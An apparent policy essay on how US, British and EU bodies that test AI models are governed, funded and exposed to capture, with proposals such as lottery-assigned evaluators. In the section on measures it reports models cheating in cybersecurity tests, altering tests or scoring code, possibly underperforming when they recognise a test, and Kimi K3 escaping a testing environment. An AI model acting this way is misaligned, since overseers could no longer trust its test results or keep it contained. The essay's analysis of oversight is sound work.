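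The centre still publishes some work, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments in June, but NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The centre also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model with its British counterpart that month, and is now asking for comments on draft guidance. Still, the model assessments on NIST's list since June all concern Chinese models, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that even these no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

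The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both figures are well below the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the centre would need at least to do all its work on AI readiness under the administration's AI Action Plan.

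### Drift or new orders?

The 2025 change of purpose was political redirection. Lutnick announced it and cited the president's direction. There is no sign that the staff had begun to pursue their own aims, and Transformer's sources said the staff kept testing models as they had under Biden.

The halt in publication is harder to classify. The AI Action Plan of 2025 directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship "as appropriate". If White House officials later told it not to, the staff could obey one instruction only by neglecting the other, though "as appropriate" could also be read as allowing them to withhold the evaluations. Either way, the halt looks like a decision from above. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted publication to resume, wrote to two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the head of the science office (Office of Senator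 Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Those two officials may already have been partly in charge. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited them to co-manage the centre in about April, and that three of its senior staff would now report to them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

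Some critics suspect capture, and told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. It could, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard there is little evidence of capture so far. Business leaders were among those competing to influence the government's decisions about new models, according to Transformer, but nobody has shown that a company asked for the halt. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which counts against the idea that the industry wanted it silenced. That support could still be self-interested, since a company might prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with real powers.

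The centre also lacks a statute that lists its duties. Researchers who suspect an older agency of drifting can compare its conduct with a law that Congress passed. For the centre, they have only strategies and press releases, which the next Commerce Secretary can replace. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The centre could still receive new orders that changed its work, but an official who wanted to change its purpose would have to explain how the change fitted the statute.

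### Would closeness to the White House help?

Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in 2026 give this view some support, since even an independent expert body is not much use if nobody consults it. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but the centre was only peripherally involved, even though it is part of that department. It seems to have tested one of the models days before the block, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but according to Transformer the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

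Britain's institute is close to the government too. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than the American centre. It can still publish unflattering results about leading models.

So reporting to the president is less worrying than reporting that nobody else can see. Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders knowing enough to complain. If the centre finds a dangerous flaw and reports it only to the White House, Congress can't tell whether officials fixed it, ignored it or never received the report. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the same month, senators asked in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of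 Senator Gillibrand, 2026) what public process and standards the administration uses when it limits access to a model. They offered to accept a classified annex, which seems a reasonable way to protect real secrets and disclose the rest.

### Britain's institute depends on goodwill

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In early 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security and away from matters such as bias. This was also political redirection, though milder than in the American case.

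Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that in October 2026 the government announced plans that include changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents. A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as relying on the companies' goodwill.

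A tester that relies on AI developers for access to their models has a reason to go easy on them. A developer could stop sharing its models with a government that embarrassed it, just as Gujarat's factories could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. So far there is little sign of this in Britain. The institute found a way to defeat the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the result, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-5.6. The institute also published a finding, reported by CyberScoop, that every model it tested for cheating in a set of cybersecurity exercises had tried to cheat, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

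This is encouraging, but it comes from a period when being tested was good publicity. A developer that fixes a flaw before release can present the test as proof of its care. Co-operation would be harder to sustain if the institute concluded that a company should not release a model at all, because the company would lose money by co-operating. The institute might also lose some goodwill if it became a regulator, a prospect that Taylor (2026) considers in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as calls for regulation grow.

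### The European Union's regulator has the powers but no record

The European Commission's AI Office has enforcement powers that the American and British bodies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the models, including their source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the companies' duties did.

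Four months is too little time to judge how the office will use them. As part of the Commission, it answers to politicians who also want Europe to have a successful AI industry, and it must encourage innovation as well as enforce the Act. The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of missions. Carrigan's research on that agency suggests that the mix is a risk but that splitting the work may be worse, because people who help companies build models learn things that enforcers need to know.

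In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the AI Act largely copied procedures AI companies had already invented. Even if so, this wouldn't prove that the companies captured the law, because legislators who had to regulate a new technology quickly may have copied the only procedures they could find. But an office that enforces the industry's own procedures may overlook whatever the industry left out.

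### Proposals for a new overseer

The American administration has so far relied on agreements. It signed an accord with six developers and created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has four leaders and no statutory authority. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that one of the four, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a body to regulate itself.

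Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release to be tested for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to deceive people. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States.

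The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls the form reasonable but lists five questions the plan leaves open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

On independence, the council's experts compare the plan with credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 crisis were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public governors a majority over those from industry. The experts warn that this protection can weaken if public governors acquire conflicts of interest. On a board with seven public governors and five from industry, for example, the industry's view could win by seven votes to five if two of the public governors hope to work for a developer, even though public governors still outnumber those from industry.

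Testing AI raises a national security problem that overseeing stockbrokers does not, because a test may reveal how to build a weapon. A body that holds unreleased models from every leading developer would also be an obvious target for spies. Too much secrecy would make it a branch of the intelligence services, but it might have to avoid the most dangerous subjects if it were too open. Legitimacy is another problem, since allies may not accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.

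The council's fourth question concerns access and staffing. Companies now grant access one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements, and governments have too few staff who can test advanced models. The last question is whether anyone can measure the danger of these systems well enough, since there is no settled science of testing them.

The council would separate three jobs from the start. Neutral funders would pay for writing the definition of "safe", developers would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be financed separately. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put tasks that respond differently to incentives in different jobs. The drawback is that the separate groups would have to coordinate, which went badly when separate bureaus managed offshore leasing and oil wells before 1982. The people who write AI standards would need to learn quickly when evaluators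 find that a test no longer works.

The main alternative is a government commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests a five-member body that could investigate, demand reports, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should license models or be funded by AI companies. He would prefer it to be independent of the president but doubts that Congress can still make it so. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended most limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, except at the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few other agencies.

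The voting model of McCubbins and colleagues shows why the power to dismiss commissioners matters. In the earlier example, a president who would like policy at 8 agreed with Congress on a statute at 5. Commissioners who believed in that bargain and couldn't be dismissed would keep policy at 5. A president who can dismiss them can appoint others who choose 8, then veto any law that would restore 5. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause, but he accepts that no court would enforce the promise. Congress could still rely on procedures, because a court can strike down a rule that the evidence doesn't support, whoever appointed the people who wrote it.

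Independence would not guarantee good regulation either. The Civil Aeronautics Board had it, and kept new airlines out for nearly 40 years.

Gadinis concludes from the Supreme Court's decision that a government regulator would always answer to the White House, and looks to accounting for another design. In 1973 accountants' organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards. It was run like a club until the American securities regulator refused to recognise its rules. A new board replaced it in 2001. Its members work full time, have left their firms, and are paid by a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, and auditors to check that each developer follows its standards.

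Accounting protects the independence of the people who write the standards better than that of the auditors who apply them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits, so an AI version would need to copy the standards board but not this way of hiring auditors. Regulators also had leverage over the club, which reformed because it wanted an official body to accept its rules. An AI standards board would need a government that could offer a similar incentive.

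The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more competitive arrangement in a 2025 paper, "A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence". The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers who chose to join, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

The public choice argument for private certifiers is that a single government regulator has no rival. Like Niskanen's bureau, it can exaggerate the harm from doing less, and any group that AI threatens, such as a profession afraid for its fees, needs to lobby only one office. Developers could leave a private certifier that became slow or served somebody else's interests, but they could also leave one because it was strict. Miller and Moe's work on bureaus gives no assurance that competition or privatisation will solve the problem, and in Gujarat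 auditors in a competitive market made up their readings. The government would have to withdraw authorisation from lax certifiers, and to recognise them it would need much of the expertise that the plan relies on private certifiers to supply.

### Measures that could part from safety

Any of these bodies would have to judge developers by something it can observe. The EU already uses training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

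Compute is a convenient measure because a developer has to plan and pay for it, and for years bigger training runs produced more capable models. But compute becomes a weaker guide to capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> calculations today will need only about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, well below the threshold, without anyone trying to evade it. A developer could also evade the threshold deliberately by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by having a model do more of its calculating after training. The Commission can move the threshold and can designate models that fall below it, which helps if its staff notice in time. They could also check for a suspicious number of models just under the threshold, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues did with federal salaries.

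Benchmark scores come closer to what a regulator cares about, but a system can reach a score in ways the testers didn't intend. NIST warns that agents able to run code or use the internet have many chances to do so, and other researchers have seen models alter the tests or the scoring program. The British institute's models did not reliably report cheating when asked. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a test of dangerous abilities it would overstate the danger. Safety researchers worry more about scores that are too low. If a model must score low to be released, its developer benefits from not trying hard to bring out its abilities, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on its own. As models improve, old tests also become too easy and no longer distinguish between strong models, much as China's capped air-quality index could not distinguish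 between levels of smog above its cap.

A test window before release creates a deadline. At the FDA, approvals piled up in the last month allowed, and AI evaluators with 30 days might similarly concentrate on dangers they can score quickly. If a developer changes its model every two weeks, a pre-release test covers only one of 26 versions a year. The developer's own staff may also have used the model for months before the window opened. Models from other countries may miss the window altogether. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had made it available for anyone to download, and NIST notes that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

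Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which names the abilities that would stop a release, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It is easy to check that a framework exists but hard to judge its substance. Because the company writes its own framework, it can comply by promising little. Like the agency in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, a developer could favour the work its overseer sees and put resources into documents instead of security.

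Incident reports have the same problem Levine described in employers' injury logs. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents a year. One monitors closely and reports 18, and the other hardly looks and reports three. A regulator who ranked them by number of reports would punish the one that monitors more closely. Reports are still useful as a reason to ask questions, which is how Bevan and Hood would use most hospital statistics.

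### Remedies that have worked elsewhere

Changing who hires and pays the auditors is the reform with the best evidence, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. For AI, a government could collect a levy from developers, use it to pay evaluators a fixed fee, and assign them by lottery. That would also solve part of Hassabis's problem, since the industry could pay for evaluations without any developer choosing or rewarding its own evaluator. The rules would have to bar evaluators from selling other services to the companies they test, because Chinese cities won over their assigned air monitors with extra contracts. Free computing time or early access to a new model could win over evaluators in the same way.

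A lottery needs a large enough pool of competent evaluators. If only four organisations can test a leading model for biological dangers, each will meet the same developers repeatedly, and developers will soon know which ones to win over. The pool may therefore have to be expanded before a lottery is introduced, and that takes money the American centre doesn't have.

Back-checks like Gujarat's would in one way be easier with AI than with smoke, because a second team can repeat the test on a stored copy of exactly the same model. Comparing the two measurements can catch a lazy or dishonest evaluator, but it will miss a fault in the test itself. If both teams use a benchmark the model has learned to recognise, they will get the same wrong result.

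Independent measures would help with that, such as insurance claims, reports from organisations that AI agents have attacked, or tests whose questions neither the developer nor the regulator has seen. In August an outside researcher reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a testing environment and reached the internet, according to Khanna. A month earlier the British and American bodies had jointly reported that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The escape partly confirmed, from outside, that their tests had measured something real. There may be no such measure for the worst dangers because, as with nuclear accidents, the data would come only from disasters that everyone hopes to avoid.

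Guaranteed access would stop a developer from excluding a strict tester. It would also allow surprise tests of models already in use, including those available only to the developer's staff, so testing would no longer be limited to a single window. The tests might not have to be constant, since sampling American air every third day instead of every sixth seems to have removed most of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Access without consequences is less promising, because Gujarat's extra inspections rarely led to severe penalties and achieved little. At present, no one in the American government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

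Congress could also order publication. The Interior Department was much more likely to write a rule when a statute required one than when a statute only allowed one. A statute under which the centre "shall" publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days, with a classified annex where needed, would be harder to ignore than a plan with the wording "as appropriate".

The case for limiting evaluators' later employment is weaker. Patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them, but SEC lawyers who left for defence law firms had been tougher than their colleagues. AI testers look more like the patent examiners in one respect, since an unfavourable finding directly hurts a possible employer. But several people usually work on an evaluation, which makes favours harder. A long ban would also make recruitment harder, because much of the expertise is in the companies. The head of AI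 safety at the American centre, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, and the British institute recruits people who could earn more in industry.

A narrower rule might bar evaluators from assessing a company while they are negotiating for a job there, and require the regulator to record who tested what. If former evaluators were found to have been more lenient with their eventual employers than with other companies, as the patent examiners were, there would be a good reason for a longer ban.

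### What nobody has tried on AI

No government has assigned AI evaluators by lottery and compared their findings with those of evaluators the developers chose. Nobody knows whether developers' money makes AI evaluators lenient. Compared with Gujarat's auditors, they may care more about their scientific reputation, or they may depend more on the companies that pay them.

An experiment would be limited by the small number of models. Suppose developers release 40 important models in a year, and a lottery decides which half get assigned evaluators, while developers choose the evaluators for the rest. If the chosen evaluators miss a serious flaw in six of their 20 models and the assigned ones in two of theirs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in four. It would also be hard to know what either group had missed.

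A regulator could get around both difficulties by planting the flaws. It could train a small model to misbehave in a known way, give copies to evaluators as if they were ordinary assignments, and count how many reported the problem. Repeating this with different flaws would give far more data than waiting for new releases. The regulator would still have to persuade evaluators that the model came from a paying developer, since evaluators who suspect a test will look harder than usual.
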